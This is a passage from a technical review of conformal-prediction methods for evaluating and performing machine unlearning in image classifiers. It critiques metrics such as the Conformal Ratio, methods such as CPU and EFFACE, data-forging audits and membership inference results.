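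A ratio slightly below the floor can also be informative. After random labelling removed a CIFAR-10 class, the sets for new images of that class contained 9.9 of the ten labels on average. A label picked at random would be in 99% of these sets, but the true label was in only 95.4%. The resulting ratio of 0.096 is very close to the retrained model's 0.100. But the model left out the true label more often than the others, which suggests that it had learned to reject that label rather than simply losing its knowledge of the class.

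### Set size as a measure of unwanted forgetting

Forgetting is unwanted in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Training on a new task often destroys what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris measure it by set size alone in *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). After each new task, they recalibrate on held-out images from the earlier tasks and compute the average set size on test images from those tasks. Larger sets suggest more forgetting.

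Dropping coverage makes sense here because the model has trained on neither the calibration nor the test images, so coverage stays near its target whatever the model has forgotten. In experiments by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, a small network learned five classes of images, then five more one at a time, on four simple datasets. The distance correlation between set size and accuracy on the earlier classes, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and at most 1, ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. It was usually higher when the training penalised changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. On the FashionMNIST clothing images, ordinary training never gave a correlation above 0.27, although Pitsiorlas and colleagues call the relationship strong. They also attribute the higher correlations at larger alphas to larger sets, but by their definition a larger alpha makes the sets smaller.

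### A companion score for membership attacks

Shi and Wang also proposed the MIA Conformal Ratio (MIACR), based on a membership inference attack (MIA), in the first version of their paper. MIACR is the share of the forget set for which the attack's prediction set contains only "non-member". Unlike the Conformal Ratio, it does not divide coverage by set size. It can again be read in two ways, by how close it is to the retrained model's score or by how high it is, with higher being better.

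With an alpha of 0.10 and a random tenth of CIFAR-10 deleted, MIACR was 14.7% for retraining, 17.8% for random labelling, 12.8% for NegGrad+, 7.7% for finetuning and 3.2% for gradient ascent. The score's usefulness is clearest for Bad Teacher, where the plain attack labelled 87.2% of the forget set as members, close to the retrained model's 86.9%, but MIACR was only 3.8%. An attack can therefore label about the same share of the forget set as members for two models, even when the certainty of those labels differs.

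But the published values are hard to reconcile with the plain attack. A set can contain "non-member" alone only if that is also the more probable answer, so MIACR should never exceed the share of images that the attack labels as non-members. For retraining, that share is 13.1%, but MIACR is 14.7% and rises to 24.6% when alpha is 0.20. The attack uses a support vector classifier, and common software estimates such a classifier's probabilities separately from its predictions, which could explain the mismatch. Shi and colleagues dropped MIACR from the 2026 version.

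### Is the retrained model the right target?

Alkhatib and colleagues make three arguments about using the ratio. The first is that finding the target ratio requires retraining the model, which approximate methods are meant to avoid.

They also doubt that a retrained model has forgotten enough. When they deleted clusters of similar images from CIFAR-100 and retrained, accuracy on the deleted images dropped by more than 40%, but coverage remained high with sets of about 20 of the 100 labels. If coverage is about 95%, the ratio of coverage to set size is close to 0.05, about five times the value for a model that knows nothing. They conclude that the retrained model "retains substantial knowledge about the forgotten data", so an unlearning method that matched it would preserve that knowledge.

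The main results for the ratio come from random forget sets. Alkhatib and colleagues also object to these sets, because randomly chosen images have no common feature for a model to forget and a model that generalises well will recognise most of them anyway. They therefore run no experiments with random forget sets. In their own evaluation, they count how often the true label is in a prediction set no larger than a cap, so that a very large set does not count as knowledge of the label.

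The last two arguments matter less when unlearning is meant to protect privacy. The aim is then to remove the influence of particular images, and anything a retrained model can still predict about them comes from other data, which nobody asked to remove. Alkhatib and colleagues themselves accept that approximating a retrained model is suitable when the forget set is a random part of the training data. The arguments matter more when the ratio is supposed to show that a model has lost unwanted content, because the ratio can be low even when the true label is still in nearly every prediction set.

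Either reading still requires a retrained model for comparison, although a benchmark has to train it only once for each forget set. For random forget sets, the unlearned model's results on test images can serve as a reference that takes less computation. Comparing coverage and set size separately is better than comparing their ratio, because differences in the two can cancel out in the ratio, as they did when Salun ranked first.

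## Training a model to push the true label out of the set

If forgetting has failed whenever the true label is still in the prediction set, one remedy is to train the model until the set excludes that label. Shi and colleagues do this with Conformal Prediction Unlearning (CPU), an extra loss on the forget set that can be added to any unlearning method that involves training.

### From attacking images to changing the model

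The loss comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest alteration that works by minimising its size plus a term that reaches zero once the classifier gives the label they want. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) sets out the version that accepts any wrong label, in which the term reaches zero once another label scores higher than the true one by a chosen margin.

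Carlini and Wagner change the image and leave the model alone. Shi and colleagues do the opposite. If p is the probability of a deleted image's true label and r is the highest probability of any other label, their adaptation of the loss is

max(p − r, −0.01).

Training lowers this until the rival label leads by 0.01. The loss then stays at −0.01 and has no further effect. That is enough for a misclassification, but the true label may still be in the prediction set. Shi and colleagues therefore replace p with the conformal threshold q and r with the true label's nonconformity score s:

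CPU loss = max(q − s, −0.01).

This loss stops falling only when the score is 0.01 above the threshold. They add it to the loss of an existing method:

total loss = original loss + λ × CPU loss.

The weight λ is 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in their experiments, and 0 gives the original method.

The deleted picture of a cat has a probability of 0.49 for "dog" and 0.48 for "cat". The adapted Carlini and Wagner loss is 0.48 − 0.49 = −0.01, its lowest possible value, so it no longer lowers the probability of "cat". But "cat" is still in the set, because its score of 0.52 is below the finetuned CIFAR-10 model's threshold of 0.721. The CPU loss is 0.721 − 0.52 = 0.201. If the threshold stays the same, training with this loss raises the score of "cat" until it reaches 0.731, which is a probability of 0.269.

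The threshold used in training comes from a separate calibration set from the one used for evaluation. Shi and colleagues recompute it in every epoch (one pass through the training data) because it changes with the model. This adds little running time. Finetuning took 6.8 minutes instead of 6.3 on CIFAR-10 and 22.1 instead of 20.2 on Tiny ImageNet, while retraining on CIFAR-10 took 72.1 minutes instead of 70.1.

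### Results

Finetuning alone misclassified 3.8% of the CIFAR-10 forget set, 4.8 points below the retrained model's 8.6%. Adding CPU with λ = 0.5 raised this to 7.9% and cut the gap to 0.7 points. Test accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.9%. On Tiny ImageNet the gap shrank from 7.8 points to 1.1, and test accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.6%.

The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive next to NegGrad+, which without CPU came within 0.1 points of retraining and had a test accuracy of 92.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, though, no method without CPU came as close as 1.1 points; the nearest was Bad Teacher, at 2.6 points, and it had damaged the model.

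These results depend on the choice of λ. For Tiny ImageNet, each cell below gives the error on the forget set, then the error on test images.

| Starting method | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 14.7% / 14.0% | 19.3% / 14.0% | 26.4% / 14.2% | 35.7% / 14.8% |
| Finetuning | 6.9% / 15.9% | 9.8% / 16.4% | 13.6% / 16.4% | 20.0% / 17.1% |
| Random labelling | 26.9% / 18.6% | 31.8% / 19.1% | 36.2% / 19.6% | 40.2% / 20.5% |

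With λ = 1, finetuning ends up 5.3 points above the retrained model's 14.7%. Random labelling is already above that figure without CPU, and adding CPU moves it further away. Shi and colleagues accept that methods that tend to make a model forget too much don't need CPU when the aim is to match retraining.

They also tested CPU with a different network on Oxford-Pets, a collection of cat and dog photographs. For this test they report the results of a membership inference attack, which the loss does not train on directly.

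| Method | Forget-set error, without and with CPU | Judged to be members, without and with CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 3.0%, 7.3% | 94.0%, 89.7% |
| NegGrad+ | 3.3%, 7.3% | 92.2%, 88.8% |
| Salun | 4.9%, 6.8% | 87.4%, 85.7% |
| Retraining (no CPU) | 6.5% | 86.2% |

This is probably the best evidence for CPU. All three methods move closer to retraining on both measures, and their errors on the forget set are within a point of their errors on test images. Test accuracy falls by at most one point. But the attack relies on the model's confidence, and CPU lowers the probability of the true label on the forget set, so the attack is only partly an independent check.

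### Retraining had nothing to forget

Shi and colleagues also added CPU to retraining. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 1, this raised the error on the forget set from 8.6% to 17.7%, but only from 8.2% to 9.5% on test images. On Tiny ImageNet, the forget-set error more than doubled.

The extra errors come from putting the forget set back into training, since a model retrained without that set holds no trace of it to remove. The CPU loss needs the deleted images and their true labels, so a model "retrained" with it has been trained to misclassify those images. People who had asked for their photographs to be deleted could reasonably object to this use of them.

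Shi and colleagues report that CPU with λ = 0.5 raises unlearning accuracy by an average of 3.93 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.23 points on Tiny ImageNet across the three starting methods. Retraining, one of the three, accounts for over 40% of the total increase on each dataset.

A higher error is better when the aim is to remove a bias or incorrect labels, but CPU does too little for that aim. With λ = 1, the model retrained on CIFAR-10 still classifies 82% of the forget set correctly, although the CPU loss reaches its minimum only when every true label is outside its prediction set.

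One likely reason is that the loss acts on probabilities. A label's probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the network's raw score for that label changes. This rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the loss has little effect on images the model classifies with near certainty. Similarly, in one comparison by Carlini and Wagner, their attack succeeded on 44% of images when its loss compared probabilities and on 100% when it compared raw scores.

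### Why unusually bad predictions give a deletion away

Suppose an outsider has equal numbers of deleted photographs and photographs the model never saw, along with their true labels. The Tiny ImageNet model retrained with λ = 1 misclassifies 35.7% of the deleted ones and about 14.8% of the others, so a misclassified photograph has a 35.7/(35.7 + 14.8), or 71%, chance of being a deleted one. With ordinary retraining the chance is 51%, so a misclassification is almost no evidence that a photograph was deleted.

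A badly designed unlearning procedure can make the deleted images more noticeable to an attacker, which *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) calls the Streisand effect.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) give a clear example of this in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*. They removed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with AMUN, a method that uses adversarial examples. The model then classified 87.9% of the forget set correctly, compared with 91.8% of the test images. They also ran a simple membership attack based on the loss, which would rank a deleted image as more likely than an unseen one to have been in the training set 50% of the time by chance. It did so 60.0% of the time on the original model and 41.7% of the time after AMUN.

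An attacker who suspects unlearning can reverse the ranking and be right 58.3% of the time, so a score below 50% does not mean extra privacy. With the ranking reversed, the deleted images were almost as easy to pick out as before. When Mirlach and colleagues deleted 10% of the images instead, the same attack scored 49.8% after AMUN, so a method that overshoots in one setting may not in another.

Hiding the probabilities may not be enough to prevent this kind of leak. *Apollo* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2025) proposes an attack on unlearned models that uses only the predicted labels. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that approximate unlearning leaves residues in the model that help attackers target the unlearned data.

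There is similar evidence for language models. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that an attacker who cannot retrieve the forgotten knowledge may still infer what the developer chose to remove. That could expose sensitive training data or the developer's internal policies. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found detectable traces of unlearning in models' answers and internal representations, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the forgotten material. However, detecting that a model has undergone unlearning is a weaker result than identifying a particular deleted item. None of these studies tests CPU, so it is unknown how far CPU exposes deleted images to a strong attack.

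In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues proposed a way to avoid overshooting. They set aside unseen images with the same mix of classes as the forget set, save the model at several points during unlearning, and keep the version whose error on the forget set is closest to its error on the unseen images. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues describe the same rule in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024).

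The rule could also choose λ, without a retrained model for comparison. If we apply it to the Tiny ImageNet table, using test images as the unseen images, it picks λ = 0 for retraining and random labelling. For finetuning it narrowly prefers 0.5 to 1, since the two errors differ by 2.8 points at 0.5 and 2.9 at 1. (In practice the choice should use separate validation images, so that the test images remain untouched for the final evaluation.)

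### Training on the measure

CPU pushes the true label's score above the threshold, and coverage measures how often that score is still below it. So when coverage of the forget set and the Conformal Ratio fall after CPU, this shows that the training worked as intended, but not whether the images still influence the model. The second calibration set does little to reduce this circularity, because two large random samples of unseen images give similar thresholds, and the forget set is the same in training and evaluation.

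Unlearning accuracy is hardly more independent of the training objective. A label with a probability below 0.27 is rarely the model's top label, so pushing the true label out of the set nearly always makes the model misclassify the example too.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* shows how misleading this can be. In its experiments, gradient ascent and random labelling did well on error rates, but the models relearned the deleted images very quickly when retrained on them, which suggested that they had kept most of the information. Shi and colleagues report no relearning test for CPU.

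Mirlach and colleagues keep training and evaluation further apart. For each batch of deleted images, their method, ReGUn, takes unseen images from the same classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. It then trains the model to predict that average on the deleted images. They test the result with an attack that compares each image's true-label probability with its average probability under four models trained without the forget set. With 10% of CIFAR-10 deleted, this attack scored 51.0% against ReGUn and 50.2% against retraining. ReGUn's test accuracy was 90.6%, about three points below the retrained model's. The training target is also crude, because if a batch contains all ten classes equally, the average is close to 10% for every label, and a model does not normally spread its prediction so evenly on an unseen image.

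Shi and colleagues compare all the nonconformity scores of the forget set with those of the calibration images. This is a better check than coverage, which tests the distribution only at the threshold, the point CPU trains on. Forget-set scores that are too low suggest incomplete forgetting, and scores that are too high suggest overshooting. In their plots for CIFAR-10, finetuning with λ = 1 brings the two distributions close together, much as in the retrained model. This supports CPU, although they judge the match by eye and report no measure of distance.

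The paper doesn't apply the check consistently, though. When CPU moves the forget-set scores to the right, the paper calls this promising under its bias-removal criterion, even for the retrained model, whose scores already matched.

An unlearned model can match the retrained model's score distribution exactly and still retain information about particular images. Suppose the retrained model assigns a score of 0.02 to the true label of an ordinary deleted cat, and 0.95 to the label "truck" on a deleted cat that was mislabelled. An unlearned model that swaps these two scores has the same distribution, but it still predicts "truck" for the mislabelled cat, so it retains information about that example. An evaluator can detect the swap only by comparing each image's score with its score under models that never trained on it, as the attack with four reference models does.

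## Defining unlearning by coverage instead of by a retrained model

Checking deleted images one by one in this way requires several models that never trained on them. Alkhatib and Tay's *On Conformal Machine Unlearning*, posted in August 2025, proposes a definition of unlearning that doesn't require such models. The expanded version, *Conformal Unlearning*, adds Jamal as a third author.

They divide all possible examples into a group to retain and a group to forget, such as all photographs of cats. After unlearning, someone recalibrates the model and builds prediction sets for new examples. An algorithm achieves (α, β)-conformal unlearning, with β at least as large as α, if

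P(true label in the set, for the retain group) ≥ 1 − α,

P(true label not in the set, for the forget group) ≥ β.

The user picks alpha, as in ordinary conformal prediction, and runs the unlearning method to make beta as large as possible. With an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of 0.8, the prediction sets contain the true label for at least 95% of retained examples and leave it out for at least 80% of forgotten ones. A user would want a beta close to 1 for classified documents, but a lower value might be enough for a broad category such as "animals".

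Alkhatib and colleagues drop the retrained model for two main reasons. The first is that retraining takes a lot of computation. The second comes from *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), which argues that you cannot tell from a model's weights which data it learned from.

### Different data can produce the same weights

Neural networks usually train in steps, and each step computes how every example in a small batch would change the weights, then applies the average change. Thudi and colleagues point out that two batches with no example in common can have almost the same average, especially if the batches are large. If the changes from single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. The probability that this average lies at least ε from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²),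 and two averages that both lie within ε of that value differ by at most 2ε. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the probability is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 1% for batches of 10,000.

A company could exploit this to avoid unlearning. Suppose it keeps a log of the weights at every step and the batch that produced the next ones. An auditor recomputes the steps and accepts the log if the results agree within a small tolerance, which allows for rounding differences between hardware. When a customer asks the company to delete a photograph, the company looks for a substitute for each batch that contained it, one that produces nearly the same next weights. The new log passes the audit and no longer includes the photograph, but the weights have not changed. If unlearning only means having weights that training without the photograph could have produced, the company has already unlearned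 it.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging and tried it on a small network that reads handwritten digits. For a step that used the unwanted image, they drew many random batches from the other images and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ when all the substitutes came from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the training data. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, so a company can claim only that it ran a suitable procedure, and has to let somebody check that it did.

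Later work suggests that forging is harder than this. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the weights differ when someone honestly repeats a training step. Errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than these differences, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at ordinary rounding noise would catch those attacks. They also conjecture that finding a perfect substitute made of valid images may be computationally infeasible, even for simple models.

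In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculate how rare forging data are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of data points that reproduce a given update within ε shrinks in proportion to ε. Their more general bound shrinks as ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the update. If d − r is 8, making ε ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They infer that a forger needs unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. But the batches that Thudi and colleagues found consist of ordinary training images, so the size of the error is probably the better clue in their case.

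The forgeability argument also fits random deletions better than deletions of whole classes or clusters, which are the only kinds that Alkhatib and colleagues test. The main theorem of Thudi and colleagues assumes that the original and substitute data are random samples from the same source. A dataset with all the cats removed isn't such a sample, and Dixit and colleagues note that removing a class or cluster is particularly likely to change the retrained model.

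The argument also does not lead naturally to coverage. Thudi and colleagues wanted auditors to verify the unlearning procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) takes this approach using zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a computation followed the rules without revealing its inputs, and it includes defences against two known forging attacks. Alkhatib and colleagues write that forgeability is not a concern under their definition, because any model that meets the two conditions counts as having unlearned. This is true, but only because their definition does not depend on which data the model learned from.

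### Why random deletions cannot qualify

In the first version of the paper, Alkhatib and Tay call random forgetting "meaningless". They argue that real requests have a target, such as all of one person's records or a batch of known errors, and that removing random examples changes the training data by no more than sampling noise.

The definition cannot handle random deletions. If the forget set is chosen at random, new examples from the forget group have the same distribution as any other new examples. The ordinary coverage guarantee then keeps their miscoverage at or below alpha, so beta cannot exceed alpha whatever the algorithm does.

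This leaves out a realistic privacy case. If a hundred unrelated customers each asked a company to delete one photograph, those photographs would look much like a random selection. A high beta would be the wrong goal for them, because the model should still recognise similar photographs.

### Two consequences of the definition

Let f be the forget group's share of new examples, and suppose that the calibration set has the same mix. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in the two groups:

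overall coverage = (1 − f) × retained coverage + f × forgotten coverage.

The ordinary guarantee keeps this weighted average at 1 − α or more. Suppose an algorithm meets the second condition, so forgotten coverage is at most 1 − β. Since β is at least α, forgotten coverage is also at most 1 − α. If retained coverage were below 1 − α, the weighted average would be too, which contradicts the guarantee. Retained coverage must therefore be at least 1 − α, so any algorithm that meets the second condition also meets the first.

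This makes the first condition weak protection for the rest of the model, since recalibration restores coverage even for a badly damaged one.

The same equation limits beta. Retained coverage cannot exceed 100%, so

1 − α ≤ (1 − f) + f(1 − β) = 1 − fβ,

and therefore fβ ≤ α. With an alpha of 0.05 and a tenth of the data forgotten, beta is at most 0.5. Out of 10,000 new photographs, the sets can leave out the true label for about 500 on average. If 1,000 of the photographs belong to the forget group, then even a method that puts all 500 misses there reaches only half of them. To leave out the true label every time, the forget group has to make up no more than 5% of the data, or the user has to accept a higher alpha.

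Because of this limit, recalibrating a model can change whether it appears to have forgotten the data, even though the model itself stays the same. Suppose the forget group makes up 5% of the data, and a method reaches a beta of 0.8 when alpha is 0.05. If someone recalibrates the same model with an alpha of 0.01, beta can be at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the sets contain the true label for at least 80% of the forgotten examples. The sets will also contain more wrong labels than before.

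Changing the nonconformity score can also return labels to the prediction sets. Alkhatib and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the sets' coverage unchanged, and that a slightly different score weakens the guarantees by a limited amount. They offer no guarantee for a very different score.

The definition allows beta to be as low as alpha, which requires no unlearning. A model that covers 95% of both groups already satisfies it with alpha and beta both at 0.05. Some classes start with a much higher beta. Under this definition, the water jug class in the experiments of Ding and colleagues was nearly half forgotten before anyone tried to remove it. Alkhatib and colleagues accept this kind of result, and say that no unlearning is necessary if the original model already misses the forget group often enough.

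### When no calibration examples from the forget group are available

Calibrating on the right mix requires examples from the forget group that someone kept out of training, possibly long before anyone knew what the model would have to forget. Without them, the evaluator can calibrate only on retained data. Alpha then no longer limits beta, because the forgotten examples have no effect on the threshold.

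In this case, the two conditions imply a difference in scores. If the threshold is fixed and one forgotten and one retained example are drawn independently, the forgotten example's true label scores above the threshold with probability at least β, and the retained example's true label scores at or below it with probability at least 1 − α. Both happen with probability at least β(1 − α). With β = 0.8 and α = 0.05, the true label therefore fits the forgotten example worse than the retained one at least 76% of the time. A model retrained without a whole class would show a similar difference, so when a whole class is forgotten, this difference is not a sign of overshooting.

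All these results concern new examples. They need a correction for the coverage gap when applied to forgotten examples from the training set, and Alkhatib and Tay treat them as approximations in that case.

### A regression model that forgets completely

Alkhatib and colleagues prove that a beta of 1 is possible for a model that predicts a number. The score is the distance between the true value and the prediction, and the forget group is a region of the input space. Before unlearning, the model's predictions differ from the true values only by random noise of at most σ.

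The idea is to find a direction in which to move the weights that hardly changes the predictions in the retain region but changes them a lot in the forget region. Let a_R be the highest rate of change in the retain region, a_F the lowest in the forget region, and L a limit on how quickly these rates themselves vary. After a step of length γ,

error in the retain region ≤ γa_R + σ + Lγ²/2,

error in the forget region ≥ γa_F − σ − Lγ²/2.

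The proof needs a step for which the second bound exceeds the first. With Δ = a_F − a_R, such steps exist if Δ² > 8σL, and they lie between

(Δ − √(Δ² − 8σL)) / 2L and (Δ + √(Δ² − 8σL)) / 2L.

If retained examples also make up at least 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) of the data, where n is the number of calibration examples, the threshold is smaller than every error in the forget region, so no interval there contains the true value.

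For example, let σ = 0.1, L = 1, a_R = 0.5 and a_F = 2. Any step between about 0.15 and 1.35 works. A step of 0.5 keeps errors in the retain region at or below 0.475 and raises those in the forget region to at least 0.775. A threshold of at most 0.475 therefore excludes every forgotten value.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model stays as accurate as it was. No error exceeded 0.1 before the step, so the retained predictions may need intervals almost five times as wide afterwards. The model is also never right in the forget region, whereas a model that had never learned about that region would presumably be right there occasionally.

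### Ignoring sets that are too large to be useful

A classifier's prediction set can contain the true label of a forgotten example without revealing much. Alkhatib and colleagues imagine a system that sorts documents into 20 categories, one of them confidential. If the confidential label appears in a set of ten labels, the user has learned little, but its appearance in a set of five may count as a leak.

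They therefore also state the two conditions with limits on set size, c for retained examples and d for forgotten ones. In practice, they measure how often the set contains the true label among retained examples whose sets have at most c labels, and how often the set lacks the true label among forgotten examples whose sets have at most d labels. Because the two frequencies are kept separate, they cannot cancel out as coverage and set size can in the Conformal Ratio.

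But the calculation excludes examples with larger sets. Suppose a model cannot narrow down the labels of 90 out of 100 forgotten documents, so their sets exceed the limit. The other ten have small sets that contain the true label. The measured miscoverage is then zero, the worst possible result, because it is based on only those ten documents. Anyone using these frequencies should report how many examples they are based on.

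This happened in the experiments with ∇τ, a competing method that raises the loss on forgotten images until it is at least as high as the loss on validation images. In one test on ImageNet100, which consists of 100 ImageNet classes, ∇τ damaged the model so much that the threshold was 1.00 and every set contained all 100 labels. With both limits at 50, no image remained to be counted, and Alkhatib and colleagues recorded zero for both frequencies. They cite this zero as evidence that the sets still contained the true labels, but the sets contained every other label too.

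### EFFACE

Alkhatib and colleagues also designed an algorithm for their definition, called EFFACE. It adjusts the weights to minimise

miscoverage of the retain set − miscoverage of the forget set,

while keeping the average set sizes within chosen limits. An optional penalty discourages the weights from moving far from their original values.

A label is either in the set or not, so a small change to the weights usually leaves the miscoverage as it was, and training gets no indication of which way to go. EFFACE replaces this all-or-nothing count with a smooth curve. An example whose true label has score s contributes

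1 / (1 + e^(−κ(s − t))),

where t is the threshold and κ sets the steepness, which is 5 in the experiments. Take the deleted cat whose true label scores 0.52 when the threshold is 0.78. It is in the set, so its actual miscoverage is 0, but its smoothed value is 0.21. Training can now raise this value gradually by raising the score.

At first, training also adjusted the threshold, but the model tended to settle on an easy threshold that minimised the objective. EFFACE instead recomputes the threshold every epoch from the scores of the data it uses for unlearning. After training, EFFACE sets the final threshold using a separate calibration set. The extra passes through the data take time, and EFFACE ran for 341 seconds on ImageNet100, compared with 98 for SCRUB.

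EFFACE differs from CPU mainly in that it also tries to keep the true labels of retained examples in their sets, while CPU only raises the scores of forgotten examples. The limits on set size matter less than the full name, "EFFiciency constrAined Conformal unlEarning", suggests. Alkhatib and colleagues report that changing these limits made no difference unless they were unreasonably small, such as fewer than five labels on CIFAR-100. They also set the penalty on weight changes to zero in the main experiments.

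A theoretical bound implies that the solution will be nearly as good on new data as on the data used for unlearning, provided there are enough examples relative to the model's complexity. Such bounds are usually too loose to be informative for large neural networks, so the case for EFFACE depends on the experiments.

### Results on ImageNet100

In the main experiment, Alkhatib and colleagues sorted the ImageNet100 images into 100 clusters by how similarly a RepVGG-A2 network represented them, and chose five clusters to forget. The unlearning methods used images from the network's training data. Alpha was 0.05, and both size limits were 50. Because about 5% of the images were to be forgotten, the cap on beta was close to 1. The results exclude ∇τ because all its prediction sets exceeded the size limit.

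| Method | Accuracy on forgotten training images | Miscoverage of forgotten training images | Miscoverage of unseen images from the same clusters | Accuracy on unseen retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 91.5% |
| SSD | 84.9% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 90.9% |
| Bad Teacher | 52.8% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 89.7% |
| Random labelling | 28.2% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 88.9% |
| SCRUB | 43.3% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 89.4% |
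| EFFACE | 5.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 85.6% |

EFFACE is far ahead on miscoverage, which is what it trains for. The unseen images are a reasonable check on this because EFFACE did not train on them, and its result there is almost the same. The check is necessary because a method can learn to reject particular images, as random labelling mostly did. Its sets left out the true label for nearly all the forgotten images it used for unlearning, but for only 24% of all the forgotten training images.

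EFFACE lowered accuracy on unseen retained images by 5.9 points (last column), the largest drop in the table, while their coverage rose from 98% to almost 100%. Someone who looked only at the two conditions in the definition would think the model had improved.

RepVGG-A2 may also have been trained on some of these supposedly unseen images. The original model's sets cover 98% of them instead of the intended 95%. Alkhatib and colleagues took the images from the training part of ImageNet100 and downloaded the network with weights already trained on ImageNet. With ResNet-18, the other network they used on ImageNet100, coverage of unseen retained images was 96% after retraining, close to the target.

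EFFACE loses most of its lead when the unlearning methods have to use stand-in images that the original model did not train on. Its miscoverage on the forgotten training images is then 0.58, compared with 0.56 for SCRUB.

Whole classes are easier to remove than clusters. With five classes forgotten and training images available, EFFACE left out the true label for practically all forgotten images, both trained and unseen. SCRUB averaged 0.78 on the trained images but varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.25). With stand-in images, the figures were 0.79 for EFFACE and 0.65 for SCRUB.

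The results are less one-sided on other datasets. ∇τ, which collapsed on ImageNet100 clusters, beat EFFACE when five CIFAR-100 classes had to be forgotten and training images were available. It reached a miscoverage of 1.00 on both trained and unseen images, while EFFACE reached 0.89 and 0.92. A single experiment is therefore not enough to tell which method is better.

The choice of network matters at least as much. On ResNet-18, with five clusters forgotten and no effective limit on set size, EFFACE's miscoverage of the forgotten training images was only 0.29, though this is still higher than the 0.09 for a retrained model and 0.08 for PABI. PABI is a certified method, which means the distribution of its weights is mathematically guaranteed to be close to that of a training procedure that never used the forget set.

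The comparison with CPU also used ResNet-18, this time with ten clusters forgotten. With the limit on beta at about 0.5, EFFACE's prediction sets excluded the true label, as intended, for 27% of unseen images from the forgotten clusters and 17% of the forgotten training images. CPU's sets excluded it for only 7% and 2%.

Both methods produced very large prediction sets. Alkhatib and colleagues report coverage of unseen retained images and the Conformal Ratio, and dividing coverage by the ratio gives an average set size of about 24 labels for CPU and 33 for EFFACE. These sizes are rough because the ratios are rounded to two decimals. A classifier that lists a third of all possible labels for an ordinary retained photograph is not much use, even if the right label is nearly always among them.

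### A retrained model fails the test

The forgotten images cannot have influenced the retrained model, although Alkhatib and colleagues treat its low miscoverage, like PABI's, as a sign of fake conformal unlearning. Its prediction sets leave out the true label for 9% of the forgotten images and 9% of unseen images from the same clusters, as we would expect if it treats both as new. A cluster isn't a label, so other images with the same labels probably remained in the training data, which would let the model recognise most images in both groups.

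A model can also pass the test while the deleted data still influence it. A network may have learned about fur and whiskers from photographs of cats, and this helps it recognise dogs and foxes. If EFFACE then pushes "cat" out of the sets for cat photographs, beta rises, but the network may keep the rest of what it learned from them. Yoon and colleagues' example of stolen mathematical solutions raises the same problem. A network that never learned to recognise cats, despite training on thousands of them, would pass without any unlearning.

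Beta measures how far a model has lost, or stopped showing, its knowledge of a group, not whether particular examples still influence the model. It fits the second of two aims that Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish, which is removing a concept or an ability. For that aim, a retrained model is a poor standard if it can learn the concept from other data. Someone who wants a classifier to stop naming a confidential category can reasonably prefer a high beta to a close match with retraining, but a high beta doesn't show that a request to delete personal data has been honoured.

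The same experiments give a better hint about influence when we compare miscoverage on the forgotten images that the model trained on with miscoverage on unseen images from the same clusters. After EFFACE was applied to ResNet-18 with training images, miscoverage was 0.29 on the forgotten images and 0.33 on the unseen ones. The retrained model shows no such difference. The gap is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the model still retained a little information about the images it had trained on.

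Alkhatib and colleagues looked for this kind of memory with a membership inference attack. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to distinguish forgotten images the model was trained on from forgotten images it never saw, using the model's loss, confidence and similar outputs. The score is the attack's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, so zero is ideal. In the test with five clusters and stand-in images, every method scored between 0.04 and 0.09. Alkhatib and colleagues take these low scores as a sign that the forgotten images are well protected.

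SSD had the lowest score, at 0.04, although in this test it had left the model practically unchanged. The model still classified 93.3% of the training images it was meant to forget correctly, the same as before, and their miscoverage was 0.00. An attack that scores this low on such a model would presumably score about as low on the original, which had trained on the images. The scoring method may also hide successful attacks. If 95% of the images in the test were training images, always guessing "member" would be right 95% of the time, and even a perfect attack could improve on that by only five percentage points.

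## Language models: sets of answers, and unlearning by checking each answer

A classifier has a fixed list of labels, and split conformal prediction tests each one. A language model can answer a question with almost any text, so there is no complete list to test. The same correct answer can also be worded in many ways, such as "1997" and "in June 1997". Several methods work around these problems. In February 2026, a group at Google adapted one of them to unlearning, using it to check a model's answers instead of changing its weights.

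### Multiple-choice questions

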